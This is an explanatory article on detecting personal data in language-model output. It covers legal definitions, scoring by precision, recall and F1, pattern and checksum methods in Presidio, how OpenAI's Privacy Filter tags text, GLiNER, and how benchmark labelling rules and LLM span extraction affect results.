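# Detecting personal data in the output of language models: entity types, context and languages

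## Personal data, identifiers and how detection is scored

Personal data detection is the automatic marking of information about identifiable people in text. Organisations use it to clean records before storing them or training models on them. They also use it to check the output of language models, which can repeat details from the user's prompt, from a file the model looked up or from its training text. A detector may use patterns, a small model trained for the task, or a general language model that follows instructions. Testers score all three in much the same way, by comparing the detector's marks with an answer key.

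### What a detector returns

Suppose an office assistant built on a language model gives a member of staff this invented answer:

> Marta Oyelaran, date of birth 14 March 1987, lives in Ormskirk. Call her on 0151 496 0732 or write to marta.o@example.org. The office closes on 25 December.

A detector that made no mistakes would return five spans, or exact stretches of characters. For each span, it gives the start position (counting from zero), the position just after the last character, and a label for the type of detail.

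| Text | Label | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Oyelaran | name | 0 | 14 |
| 14 March 1987 | date of birth | 30 | 43 |
| Ormskirk | town | 54 | 62 |
| 0151 496 0732 | phone | 76 | 89 |
| marta.o@example.org | email | 102 | 121 |

With these positions, producing a masked version is simple substitution:

> [NAME], date of birth [DATE OF BIRTH], lives in [TOWN]. Call her on [PHONE] or write to [EMAIL]. The office closes on 25 December.

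The model card for Privacy Filter, OpenAI's free-to-download detector, shows the output for a one-line example about a man and his street address (OpenAI, 2026). Each span comes with a label, its start and end positions, the original text and a placeholder. Privacy Filter has eight labels: person, address, email, phone, URL, date, account number and "secret", which covers passwords and access keys. Other detectors use different categories. Privacy Filter has no separate label for towns, so they have to fall under address, and OpenAI counts passport and tax numbers as account numbers when it tests the model. The software around the detector can use the spans to mask the text, delete it, replace it with invented details, raise an alert or send the passage to a human reviewer.

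### What the law counts as personal data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone can identify them "directly or indirectly", for instance from a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, or facts about their body, finances or culture. This includes identification using information outside the text, by any means that the data holder or anybody else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A record in which a code replaces a person's name is still personal data if additional information could link the code to that person.

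Under this definition, whether a string is personal data depends on whom or what it relates to, not just on its format. The regulation does not cover the dead or companies, including company names and contact details, so the same eleven digits can be personal data after Marta's name but not after the name of a plumbing firm. The regulation makes no general exception for public figures, but detectors can be narrower than the law. A minister's name is personal data under European law, while OpenAI defines its person label as the name of a private person.

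The European definition of personal data may change. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Commission had proposed an amendment under which data that someone could use to identify an individual would not necessarily be personal. The member states had agreed to keep the existing wording, and the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

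US agencies use the term personally identifiable information, or PII. OMB, the budget office of the US president, defined it in Circular A-130 (2016) as information that can "distinguish or trace an individual's identity", either alone or combined with other information that is linked or linkable to that person. The archived government page *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* quotes OMB's guidance that the definition is "not anchored to any single category of information or technology" and calls for a case-by-case assessment. Health.mil's *What is Personally Identifiable Information (PII)?* (2021) notes that other information can become PII whenever additional facts become public, so the same text can become PII without being changed. For example, a job title and a shift that identified nobody last week may identify one nurse after the clinic publishes its staff rota.

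Both definitions rest on a distinction between direct and indirect identifiers. A direct identifier usually points to one person or account by itself. The Federal Privacy Council's *Glossary* reproduces 2003 OMB guidance that gives a name, an address, a Social Security number, a telephone number and an email address as examples. An indirect identifier is a detail that many people share, such as gender, ethnicity or home town, but that can single someone out in combination with others. Marta's phone number and email address are direct identifiers. Her full name is also one by convention, although many people share a name like John Smith. Her birth date and her town are indirect identifiers, and few people will share both.

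*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction between direct and indirect identifiers into its test of anonymisation tools. If an attacker can recover even one direct identifier from the masked text, it sets the risk of re-identification to 1, the maximum. Otherwise, it calculates the risk from the indirect identifiers.

Sensitivity is a different property from identifiability. Article 9 of the GDPR singles out special categories of data and prohibits their processing unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The categories are:

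- racial or ethnic origin;
- political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and trade union membership;
- genetic data, and biometric data that someone uses to identify a person;
- health, sex life and sexual orientation.

Many of these details don't identify anyone on their own. "She has asthma" is true of millions of women, but next to Marta's name it reveals something she may have told only her doctor. A detector built around identifiers can miss such a sentence. For example, none of Privacy Filter's eight labels covers health, religion or politics.

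### Precision, recall and F1

Now suppose we run a weaker detector on the answer about Marta. It marks her name, birth date and email address but misses the town and the phone number. It also marks "25 December", which is the day an office closes and not personal data. That makes three true positives (TP), one false positive (FP) and two false negatives (FN), the items it should have marked but did not.

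Precision is the share of the detector's marks that are correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

Recall is the share of the personal data present that the detector found:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.60$$

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{0.90}{1.35} \approx 0.67$$

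F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector can't get a good score by doing well on only one of them. A program that marked every word of a document as personal data would have perfect recall, but if one word in twenty were personal data, its precision would be 0.05. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.53, while F1 would be below 0.10.

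Testers who work with many documents also have to choose how to average. They can pool all the items (micro-averaging) or score each entity type and take the mean (macro-averaging). If a detector finds all of 90 email addresses and none of 10 passport numbers, its pooled recall is 0.90 but its average recall per type is 0.50. Differences between types matter in practice. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a robustness test of PII detectors, found a language model unsuitable for use on its own because it was so weak on some types, even though it had the highest overall F1.

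### Matching a mark to the answer key

The calculation above treated each mark as either right or wrong, but a detector often finds an item and gets its edges wrong. For example, the weaker detector might mark "Oyelaran" and leave out "Marta".

Exact matching requires a span's start, end and label to agree with the answer key. The clipped name therefore counts as a false mark and the full name as a miss, so one error is counted twice. Partial matching accepts any overlap between two spans with the same label, so the clipped name counts as correct. Token-level matching scores each small unit of text separately. If the units are whole words, Marta's five details contain ten words, and the detector marks seven words, five of them correctly.

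| Matching rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Partial | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Token-level | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The detector's output is identical in all three rows.

Exact matching remains the most common rule, according to *RedactionBench* (2026), even though it treats a span that is off by one character as an error. Errors that small are easy to make. For example, the sample output in OpenAI's model card ends the street address at position 31 in a 30-character sentence, so an exact-match scorer would reject that span.

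The multilingual benchmark *REDACT* (2026) uses partial overlap as its main measure because boundaries may vary even when the detection decision is correct. It also reports exact scores and a "fuzzy" score, which requires an overlap of at least half of the shorter span. "Oyelaran" would pass the fuzzy rule too, because the whole of the shorter span lies inside the longer one. *Mind the Gap* also accepts any overlap, and gives the example of "South Brandytown, PA", where people can reasonably disagree about whether the state belongs to the place name. However, it describes its scores as an optimistic upper bound for redaction. When detection is used to mask text, a detector can earn full credit for Marta's name even though her first name stays visible.

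Real systems show gaps as large as the one in the table. On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic multilingual dataset, OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter has an F1 of 0.960 when scored by token and 0.926 when scored by whole span. On CredData, a collection of passwords and keys in computer code, the figures are 0.842 and 0.617. OpenAI attributes the lower span scores on CredData partly to disagreements about where a credential begins and ends.

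Comparisons between detectors are therefore of little use unless both are scored by the same rule. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation on 32 benchmarks, gives Privacy Filter credit only for exact position matches, but gives a rival tagger, based on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, credit for any overlap. Where the rival scores higher, the more lenient rule may be the reason.

The choice of reference labels can change scores even more than the matching rule. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) scored the same predictions on the same text against two sets of labels. Recall was up to 69 percentage points lower under the dataset's original labels than under the paper's own. OpenAI staff read through Privacy Filter's apparent errors and found that many were correct detections of personal data that the dataset had failed to label. After a review identified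 about 10,000 missing labels, precision on PII-Masking-300k rose from 0.940 to 0.968. These corrections could only raise the score, because OpenAI stopped counting false alarms that turned out to be real personal data but did not correct the apparent misses. It left the misses unchanged because its automatic reviewer agreed with human reviewers on only 85% of them.

### When a single miss is enough

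Recall is an average over items, while the harm from a leak can come from one item. Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% and reads an answer with five personal details. If its misses are independent of one another, the chance that it catches all five is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

If a detector catches each personal detail with 95% probability, and its misses are independent, it will leave something exposed in nearly one in four answers that contain five details. With ten details, it would fully clean only about 60% of answers. To fully clean 95% of five-detail answers, it would need a recall of about 99% per item.

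The 77% estimate assumes that misses are independent, which is a simplification. A detector may miss several details in the same unusual passage. If misses always clustered this way, 95% of answers would be clean. If no answer contained more than one miss, 75% would be. The estimate is near the low end of that range, but 95% recall still does not guarantee that 95% of answers are clean.

*LeakageBench* (2026) tests redaction on images of documents. It counts a page as leaking if the detector misses even one identifier, and reports the share of pages that leak separately from the average F1. Its headline figure also requires the detector to label each identifier correctly. Masking doesn't require this, since a detector that labelled the town of Ormskirk as a surname would still hide it, so the error analysis includes a version that ignores labels.

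Another weakness of recall, which Krčo and colleagues stress, is that it gives every item the same weight. The weaker detector missed Marta's town and her phone number, and each miss lowered its recall by 0.20. But a stranger can call her with the number, while the town alone only narrows the search to thousands of people. A tool can reach high recall by removing details that barely narrow the search and still leave the one that identifies the person.

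These are reasons to favour recall, and some testers do so with F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight. The weaker detector's F2 is 0.63, a little below its F1, because its recall is lower than its precision. But a filter that masked every answer completely would never leak anything, so a leak rate should be reported with a measure of over-redaction, the masking of text that is not personal data. Masking "25 December", for example, would leave the reader not knowing when the office closes. OpenAI warns that excess redaction can remove context that people need for reviews and decisions in medical, legal or financial work. Krčo and colleagues found that Microsoft's Azure service reduced the risk of re-identification more than any other tool they tested, but often over-redacted. Privacy Filter lets its users adjust this balance by changing how readily it starts and extends a span.

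How much masking is too much depends on what a detector is for, and there are four main views. The first is that a detector should find every item on a fixed list of types, such as names, dates and phone numbers. The second is that a language model should read the whole passage and judge from the context which details are personal. The third, which is closer to the legal definitions, is that the test should be whether the details left in the text, taken together, still identify someone. The fourth is that the test should be whether this particular recipient should have the information. For example, a receptionist who has to call someone needs the phone number that a filter would hide from a stranger.

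## Finding listed types with patterns and trained taggers

Searching for a fixed list of types is the simplest of the four approaches. An organisation chooses a method for each type. Some types are written in a fixed pattern. An email address, for example, is a run of characters followed by an @ sign and a domain name. Other types need a tagger trained on labelled examples to mark items in running text. Many detectors use both patterns and taggers.

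### The case for a fixed list

Searching for a fixed list of entity types takes little compute. Pattern matching needs no model, and a trained tagger labels a whole passage in a single pass, while a general language model writes out its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Privacy Filter, a tagger that OpenAI released in April 2026, has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but uses only about 50 million of them on any one token. It can run in a web browser or on a laptop. Speed matters for an output filter because the user waits while it checks the answer.

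A small detector can also run locally, so a hospital can check its notes for personal data without disclosing them to an outside company. OpenAI says it kept Privacy Filter small partly so that unfiltered text can stay on the device. Universities and companies can also host a detector themselves. UC San Diego's documentation page *Privacy Filter* explains how people at the university can send text to a copy on its own AI service. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reports that its teams have used Presidio, Microsoft's free detection toolkit, when connecting language models to the systems of companies with strict controls on data sharing.

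The last advantage is that people can audit a list. A lawyer can read it and object that it leaves out passport numbers. If a pattern masks the wrong thing, an engineer can find the pattern and change it. Microsoft's Presidio also has a setting that logs how it reached each decision. Trained taggers are harder to inspect because they give each token a score without a reason. But they use the same set of labels for every document, so a tester can measure recall for each type and find the types the tagger detects poorly.

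Patterns and trained taggers do not make a list of types complete. According to its project page, Presidio is not guaranteed to find all sensitive information, and users should also have other protections in place.

### Which method suits which type

Contact details are the easiest case because computers have to be able to read them. An email address with a space in the middle will not work, so people rarely write one that way. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists the method the toolkit uses for each type. Presidio matches email addresses with a pattern and then checks them against the technical standard for addresses. It also matches web addresses with a pattern, then checks that the ending (.org, say) exists. Phone numbers are harder because people add spaces, brackets and country codes as they like, and many other things are also strings of digits, so Presidio adds further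 logic to the pattern. Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov (2025) tested Presidio on *SPY*, a collection of invented legal and medical questions, and found that it caught about 92% of the labelled email addresses but only about two thirds of the phone numbers.

Names have no fixed format for a pattern to match. "Marta Oyelaran" is two capitalised words, but so is "Annual Report". A dictionary of known names would probably miss "Oyelaran", and it would mistake "Will" for a name in "Will the office be open?" Detectors therefore leave names to a trained tagger, which can use the surrounding words. For example, a capitalised word before "lives in Ormskirk" is probably a person's name. Presidio uses a general-purpose tagger to find names. Because taggers learn from examples, they do worse on names that were rare in their training data.

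A pattern can find dates, but a date's format doesn't show whether it is a date of birth. The same pattern will match both 14 March 1987, Marta's date of birth, and 25 December, a public holiday. Presidio has a single type for all dates and times, so one user, SingTeng, had to write a date-of-birth type. Some products include this type and use nearby words to decide whether a date belongs to it. In the software described in Micro Focus' *Balance Precision and Recall*, a date on its own might score 0.4 as a date of birth, while the same date after "DOB:" should score above 0.5.

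A trained tagger can use the context of the whole sentence and still mask the wrong text. OpenAI defines Privacy Filter's date label as a birth date or other date that identifies a private person, but in the example email in OpenAI's announcement, the filter masks a product's launch date.

Locations need a mixture of methods. Town names, like personal names, need a trained tagger, while postcodes have a format that a pattern can find. A street address combines a number, a street name, a town and a code in varying order, and a detector that finds only some of these parts can miss the revealing ones. Microsoft defines Presidio's location type as cities, provinces, countries and natural features such as mountains. Savkin and colleagues point out that this definition excludes street names and house numbers. With its standard settings, Presidio would hide the town in "12 Mill Lane, Ormskirk" but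 leave the street and house number.

### How Presidio combines patterns and cue words

Presidio runs a set of recognisers over the text, usually one for each type. Each recogniser returns spans with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score matters because some patterns are much more reliable than others. Text that matches the pattern for an email address is nearly always an email address, whereas any five-digit number matches the pattern for an American zip code.

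Microsoft's *Example 6* works through the zip code. The pattern is five digits, with an optional hyphen and four more. Since it would also match order numbers, prices and room numbers, the example gives each match a score of only 0.01. The recogniser also has a list of cue words, here "zip" and "zipcode". If one of them occurs near the match, Presidio adds 0.35 to the score and then raises the result to 0.4 if it is still below that:

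$$\max(0.01 + 0.35,\ 0.4) = 0.4$$

Presidio scores the number 0.4 in "My zip code is 90210" and would score it 0.01 in "Your order is 90210". If the user set the threshold at 0.3, Presidio would report the zip code and ignore the order number. The default threshold is 0, according to Microsoft, so a user who never changes it gets every match, however weak.

Presidio can also use cue words from outside the text. If the number comes from a spreadsheet column headed "zip", the software can pass the heading to Presidio along with the cell, and the score rises in the same way. Presidio compares words in their dictionary form, so plurals also count, but it compares only single words. A developer replying to SingTeng explained that the cue "date of birth" would therefore never match, but that "date" and "birth" should work as separate cues.

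This method is also crude because a cue word near a number doesn't show that the two are related. In "The zip on jacket 40318 is broken", the product code would get the same 0.4 as a real zip code.

### Checksums

Many identity and account numbers contain a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the other digits so that computers can catch typing errors. A detector can repeat the calculation and discard strings that fail. Nearly all credit card numbers use the Luhn check, which works as follows:

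1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If doubling gives a number above 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits, doubled and not. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10.

The card number 4111 1111 1111 1111 has sixteen digits, so the Luhn check doubles every other digit, starting with the first on the left.

| Digits | Contribution |
|---|---|
| The 4, doubled | 8 |
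| Seven 1s, doubled | 14 |
| Eight 1s, not doubled | 8 |
| **Total** | **30** |

The total is 30, a multiple of 10, so the number is valid. Changing the last digit to 2 would make the total 31, and swapping the first two digits would make it 27. The check catches every single-digit error and nearly every swap of adjacent digits.

By default, Presidio gives a card number that passes the Luhn check the maximum score of 1.0, whether or not a cue word is nearby. That is reasonable for most text, but a number can pass without belonging to a real card. For example, 4111 1111 1111 1111 passes, but it is a dummy number that payment companies publish so that programmers can test their software, and it has never belonged to anyone. The University of New Brunswick's *Secrets of the LUHN-10 Algorithm* notes that the check is not a form of authentication, and that websites use it only as a first test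 before they ask for authorisation.

Another problem is that random numbers can pass the test by chance. Whatever the first fifteen digits are, exactly one choice of the sixteenth makes the total a multiple of 10, so one random string in ten will pass. If a shop had 1,000 random sixteen-digit order numbers, about 100 would pass.

The Luhn check does not show what kind of number a number is, or whether it relates to a person. Mobile phone serial numbers and two nine-digit Canadian numbers all use the check. The Canadian numbers are the social insurance number, which identifies a person, and the sales tax registration number, which a business prints on its receipts.

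A checksum can also cause a detector to miss real data. If a language model copies a customer's card number into an answer and gets one digit wrong, the number fails the checksum, although fifteen of its sixteen digits are correct and a reader could recover the other with a little effort. Pdftools, a maker of redaction software, lets users choose whether a failed checksum rejects a match or only lowers its score, which leaves a chance of detecting a miscopied number.

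Many numbers have no check digit. Microsoft lists only a pattern and cue words for US Social Security numbers (nine digits), US passport numbers (nine digits) and US bank account numbers (eight to seventeen digits). A nine-digit number fits all three patterns, so a detector can tell which type it is only from the surrounding words.

### How Privacy Filter tags a sentence

Privacy Filter relies on learned context instead of written rules. OpenAI made it by turning a text generator into a tagger.

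OpenAI started with a language model similar in design to gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models, but smaller. Such a model learns by predicting the next token, so it can use only the tokens that come before. This works for generating text but makes detection harder, because the evidence may come later. In "Jordan called about her prescription", the evidence that Jordan is a person rather than a country comes after the name. OpenAI therefore removed the restriction, so that the model can use the 128 tokens on each side of the token it is labeling.

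OpenAI next replaced the model's last layer. In a generator, this layer scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. The new layer scores 33 possible tags for each token already in the text. OpenAI then trained the converted model on labelled public and synthetic text, using a large model from the GPT-5 family to label the public text that had no labels.

The 33 tags come from the eight categories. A span can be several tokens long, and the tags have to show where it starts and stops. Each category therefore has four tags:

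- B (begin) for the first token of a span;
- I (inside) for any token in the middle;
- E (end) for the last token;
- S (single) for a span of only one token.

That makes 32 tags, and the last tag, O, marks text outside any span. The categories are broad: the person label includes usernames that identify someone, and the URL label includes IP addresses. However, the secret label excludes made-up passwords in instructions.

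OpenAI's own example sentence is "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." If we treat each word as one token, which is a simplification, the correct tags are:

| Ben | Morgan | lives | at | 12 | 3rd | St. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-person | E-person | O | O | B-address | I-address | E-address |

The model doesn't output these tags directly. For each token, it gives a probability for all 33, and a separate program, the decoder, has to choose. The obvious method is to take the most probable tag for each token, but this can produce nonsense. Suppose the model gives these (invented) probabilities:

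| Token | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Ben | B-person 0.55, S-person 0.30, O 0.15 |
| Morgan | O 0.45, E-person 0.40, S-person 0.15 |

The most probable tag for "Ben" is B-person, and for "Morgan" it is O. Together, they describe a name that begins and never ends. The decoder rules this out, because after a B or I tag the only legal next tags are I and E of the same category. It compares whole sequences instead:

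| Ben | Morgan | Combined probability | Legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-person | O | 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25 | No |
| B-person | E-person | 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 | Yes |
| S-person | O | 0.30 × 0.45 ≈ 0.14 | Yes |

The best legal sequence marks the full name. If the decoder had instead repaired the illegal sequence by treating "Ben" as a complete name, "Morgan" would have stayed visible.

Even this short sentence has about 43 billion possible tag sequences (33 to the seventh power), too many to try one by one. The decoder uses the Viterbi algorithm, which moves through the text and keeps only the best route to each of the 33 tags at each token. It can safely drop worse routes to the same tag because they can't become the best one later. It therefore compares at most 33 × 33 = 1,089 steps per token. The decoder also adds a user-adjustable bonus or penalty for steps such as entering a span or staying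 in the background.

Privacy Filter accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, but each tag can depend only on text within about 1,000 tokens of it, because each of the model's eight layers reaches 128 tokens in either direction. If page one of a long contract defines "the reference" as somebody's bank account, the model can't use that definition when it tags a number on page thirty.

Users also can't change the categories when they run the model. An organisation that wants a label for medical conditions, or wants to keep all dates except birth dates, has to train the model further. OpenAI did this for its own use, training a version that distinguishes private addresses from public ones such as an official state residence.

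### Taking the labels as input

GLiNER, a family of taggers from 2024, lets the user name the types to look for instead of relying on a fixed set of labels. A GLiNER model takes those names together with the text and looks for spans that fit them. The same model can search for email addresses in one document and passport numbers in the next.

In *GLiNER2-PII*, Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026) adapted a newer version of GLiNER to personal data, training the 0.3-billion-parameter model on 42 types. Privacy Filter has one label for dates, while GLiNER2-PII has separate labels for dates of birth, document dates, expiry dates, transaction dates and other sensitive dates. A bank could use it to mask a customer's birth date and leave the payment dates, which staff need.

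Spans can also lie inside one another. "Marta Oyelaran" can be a full name that contains a first name and a last name. Privacy Filter can't represent this, because it gives every token exactly one tag. Nesting is useful for web addresses, which sometimes contain an access key. A company may want to hide the key but let its engineers see which server the address points to.

This flexibility means that someone has to choose the labels, and the model will not mark a type that nobody asks for. A user can enter a label outside the 42, but the model has not been trained on personal data of that type. The training set is also small, with 4,910 texts in seven languages. A large language model wrote and labelled all of them, and nobody checked the labels by hand.

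### What the labels count

The main objection to searching for listed types is that a list of types doesn't specify which items need hiding. Not every name does, for example. Each dataset has its own rule for which items to hide, and a detector's score depends heavily on that rule.

PII-Masking-300k, the dataset on which OpenAI reports its best results, comes from the company ai4privacy. Savkin and colleagues describe it as covering six languages and 63 types, and complain that they can't judge how representative the text is because the company keeps its method secret. OpenAI merged the dataset's types into Privacy Filter's eight and dropped those with no counterpart. The filter was not trained on this dataset, and its token F1 of 0.960, or 0.974 with the corrected labels, is excellent. However, the types in the test mostly match the types the filter detects.

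SPY instead counts only the writer's own details as personal data. Savkin and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3, write questions to a legal forum and requests for medical advice, without personal details. The model then added placeholders for details such as the writer's name, phone number and address, and a program filled these with invented values. Finally, the model added names, numbers and addresses unrelated to the writer.

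In one SPY text, Nuria Batista asks for help because a client is threatening to sue her, and she mentions an attorney, Emily Brown. SPY's answer key includes Nuria's name but not Emily's. A detector that looks for names will mark both, and the second will count as an error. Presidio often makes this error. It found about 80% of the writers' names, but only about 18% of the names it marked counted as correct.

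Privacy Filter has the same problem. Its F1 by token on SPY is 0.545, with a recall of 0.795 and a precision of only 0.414. OpenAI blames the low precision on the rule that only the writer counts, and some of the missed items on account numbers of an unusual kind. It then trained the filter on part of SPY's training data:

| Share of SPY's training data used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
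| None | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| 1% | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| 50% | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.983 |

SPY has 8,688 texts in total, so 10% of the training data is fewer than 870 texts. This is good evidence that a small tagger can learn a new rule from little data, even one that depends on whose name it is and not just on whether it is a name. Savkin and colleagues found something similar with DeBERTa, an older and smaller model. They trained it on the legal texts and tested it on the medical ones, then did the reverse, and its F1 was at least 0.88 for every type.

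Results on real letters could be worse. Every text in SPY was generated with the same series of prompts, which added the writer's details at one stage and other people's at another. A tagger could learn patterns left by that procedure as well as the intended rule. Savkin and colleagues had no suitable real data to test this, and they advise using their dataset and model only for research.

Whether SPY's rule is the right one depends on how the detector will be used. Emily Brown's name is also personal data under the European definition, so a company bound by the GDPR may be better served by the detector with the lower score. A forum that wants to hide who is asking but keep the name of the law firm would prefer SPY's rule. The company and the forum therefore can't both rely on the same F1 score to choose a detector.

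Zaratiana and colleagues used exact matching to compare five detectors on 200 SPY texts, half legal and half medical.

| Detector | Precision (legal / medical) | Recall (legal / medical) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER2-PII | 0.354 / 0.355 | 0.722 / 0.681 | 0.471 |
| NVIDIA's GLiNER model | 0.374 / 0.341 | 0.431 / 0.431 | 0.391 |
| An earlier multilingual GLiNER | 0.522 / 0.483 | 0.308 / 0.314 | 0.384 |
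| Privacy Filter | 0.250 / 0.271 | 0.640 / 0.671 | 0.373 |
| Knowledgator's GLiNER model | 0.398 / 0.389 | 0.372 / 0.319 | 0.368 |

The last four detectors in the table have nearly equal F1 scores but would behave very differently in use. Privacy Filter found about two thirds of the writers' details, while the earlier GLiNER found less than a third. However, roughly three quarters of Privacy Filter's marks were wrong by SPY's rule. Recall is the more informative measure here, because marking Emily Brown lowers a detector's precision but not its recall. GLiNER2-PII and Privacy Filter have similar recall, far higher than the rest.

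The developers of the winning model made this comparison. SPY is synthetic, but they describe it as naturally occurring text and conclude that training on synthetic data carries over to the real world. The result shows only that the model works on synthetic text from a different source.

Merging the datasets is one remedy for their different rules. In *PIIBench*, Jha (2026) combined ten public datasets, reduced their more than 80 incompatible labels to 48, and tested eight systems on a sample of 1,398 records. Presidio had the highest F1, at only 0.1385. Jha concludes that each system works only in the domain it comes from, and that none covers more than a small fraction of the types.

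The scores are so low partly because of problems with the merged labels. The most common label in the sample, with 873 of the 3,383 items, is for financial terms in company reports, such as revenue and assets. These are not personal data, and a good detector should ignore them. The person label includes ages, heights and eye colours, so a detector has to label the eye colour "brown" as a person to get full marks. Names from some source datasets have the label "person", while names from others have the label "name". Scoring requires the exact label, so a detector with one label for people will get one of these groups wrong.

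Even this doesn't fully explain the results, because a detector that missed every financial term and got everything else right would still have an F1 of about 0.85. Something may be wrong with the test itself. Presidio's F1 for email addresses was 0.13, although email addresses look much the same in any dataset and Presidio found 92% of those in SPY. Jha reports that Presidio doesn't cover computer addresses or international bank account numbers, but Microsoft lists a recogniser for each. One of the eight systems is a tagger trained on the same kind of company reports, with the same labels for financial terms. Its recall of 0.021 means about 72 correct items, so it found at most 8% of the 873 financial terms. A failure that large in the tagger's own domain suggests a problem with how PIIBench matches marks to its answer key, so the scores are weak evidence of how much personal data the other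 seven systems would miss.

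## Asking a language model to read the whole passage

A general language model can do the work of both the patterns and the tagger, without anyone having to write a pattern or train a model for the task. Given an instruction that describes what counts as personal data, the model reads the passage and lists what it finds.

### What a language model adds

The main advantage of a language model is that it can use the meaning of the text. Mathematics lessons are a good test because they are full of numbers that look like identifiers. For example, a pattern for dates may match the fraction "4/12". *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,000 online tutoring sessions from a US platform. Presidio wrongly marked 3,386 items as dates, although the sessions contained only a handful of real ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made the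 same mistake 16 times. Gemini's overall F1 was 0.821, against 0.379 for Presidio, while their recall was about the same (0.764 and 0.747).

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to prompts that tell the model which messages are about mathematics. However, Gemini had already scored 0.818 with a basic prompt that only listed 17 types, so nearly all of the gain came from simply using a language model. The answer key may also favour language models, because a language model decided which details were personal, using a prompt that the researchers had refined by checking its output on a sample. In the passages dense with mathematics, Gemini did worse than Presidio, finding 62% of the personal data compared with 72%.

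The second advantage is that a user can add an entity type by describing it. The prompt in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) defines ten types in a line or two each. Its location type includes bus stops and bridges, and its health information type covers medical conditions, treatment records and insurance. Adding such a type to Privacy Filter would require further training.

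A description can also settle awkward cases. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* gives its labelling model a page of rules, called a constitution, for each type. Under the rules for credit cards, the last four digits count if the text identifies them as part of a card number. A number that fails the Luhn checksum also counts if the text presents it as a card number, but 4111 1111 1111 1111, which passes, does not count if the text presents it as an order number. A detector that relied on the checksum would get the last two cases wrong.

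A general model has already learned many languages, so it doesn't need labelled examples in each one. The instructions can supply local knowledge instead, for example that Vietnamese names start with the family name, or that Dutch names may include "van" or "de". Accuracy still varies between languages.

### Finding the strings again

An LLM detector usually works in three steps:

1. A program sends the model the text and the list of types, with any definitions.
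2. The model returns each item it found as a string and a type.
3. The program searches the text for each string to find where it starts and ends.

For the answer about Marta Oyelaran, the model's reply might begin like this:

```
[{"type": "name", "text": "Marta Oyelaran"},
 {"type": "phone", "text": "0151 496 0732"}, ...
```

The program finds the phone number at position 76, adds its length of 13 characters and gets the end position, 89.

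The third step is needed because the model can't reliably report positions itself. A language model receives text as tokens and has no direct access to the number of characters in each. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.3 70B mark the names of people, places and organisations. Its F1, measured by overlapping characters, was 0.817 when it returned strings and 0.277 when it returned positions. Writing the position before each word of the input raised the score for positions to 0.700.

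One problem with searching for strings is that the same string can appear more than once. If the text is "Jordan flew to Jordan on Tuesday" and the model returns "Jordan" as a name, the search finds it at positions 0 and 15. Masking both hides the destination as well as the traveller. Masking only the first is right here, but in "The flight to Jordan is for Jordan" it would hide the country and leave the passenger's name visible. Masking every match is safer for redaction, but it works badly for short strings. If the model returns "24" as somebody's age, the search will also find it inside "2024" and perhaps inside a phone number.

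The program can prompt the model to specify which occurrence of a repeated term it is identifying. Semin and colleagues found that this raised Llama's F1 from 0.485 to 0.865 on an artificial test full of repeated words. It made no clear difference on ordinary text, where most names occur once.

The other problem is that models don't always copy exactly. One of the test sentences contained the French town "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen. Llama returned "Saint-Gaudens", and the search found nothing. Models also tend to correct spelling and capital letters. If a document misspells a customer's name and the model returns the correct spelling, the program will leave the name in the text even though the model detected it.

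Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, asked models to copy a little of the surrounding text with each item, which helps with repeated names but gives the model more to copy. The program could not find 8.5% of the items on average over six datasets, and 22.4% on long legal passages. None of the six datasets is a test of personal data, although two consist of labelled names. A program should therefore treat a failed search as a warning and not skip the item.

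The model can instead write out the whole text again with a tag around each item, which shows which "Jordan" the model marked. But when Štulc and Drchal tried this, 34.6% of the copies differed from the original. They then restricted the model so that at each step it could choose only a token that continues the original text or one that belongs to a tag. With this restriction, 56 of 255,312 outputs failed, all because the model never finished its answer.

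The restriction guarantees that the program can locate every item, but it doesn't help the model choose the right ones. On four of the six datasets, the restricted models were less accurate than models that returned strings with context. The method also needs the model's score for every possible next token. A chat service that returns only text doesn't provide these scores, so an organisation would have to run the model itself.

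### RECAP: combining patterns with GPT-4o

RECAP, a three-stage system from the company Centific, uses pattern matching for the types of personal data that suit it and a language model for the rest. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as covering more than 300 types in 13 locales without training.

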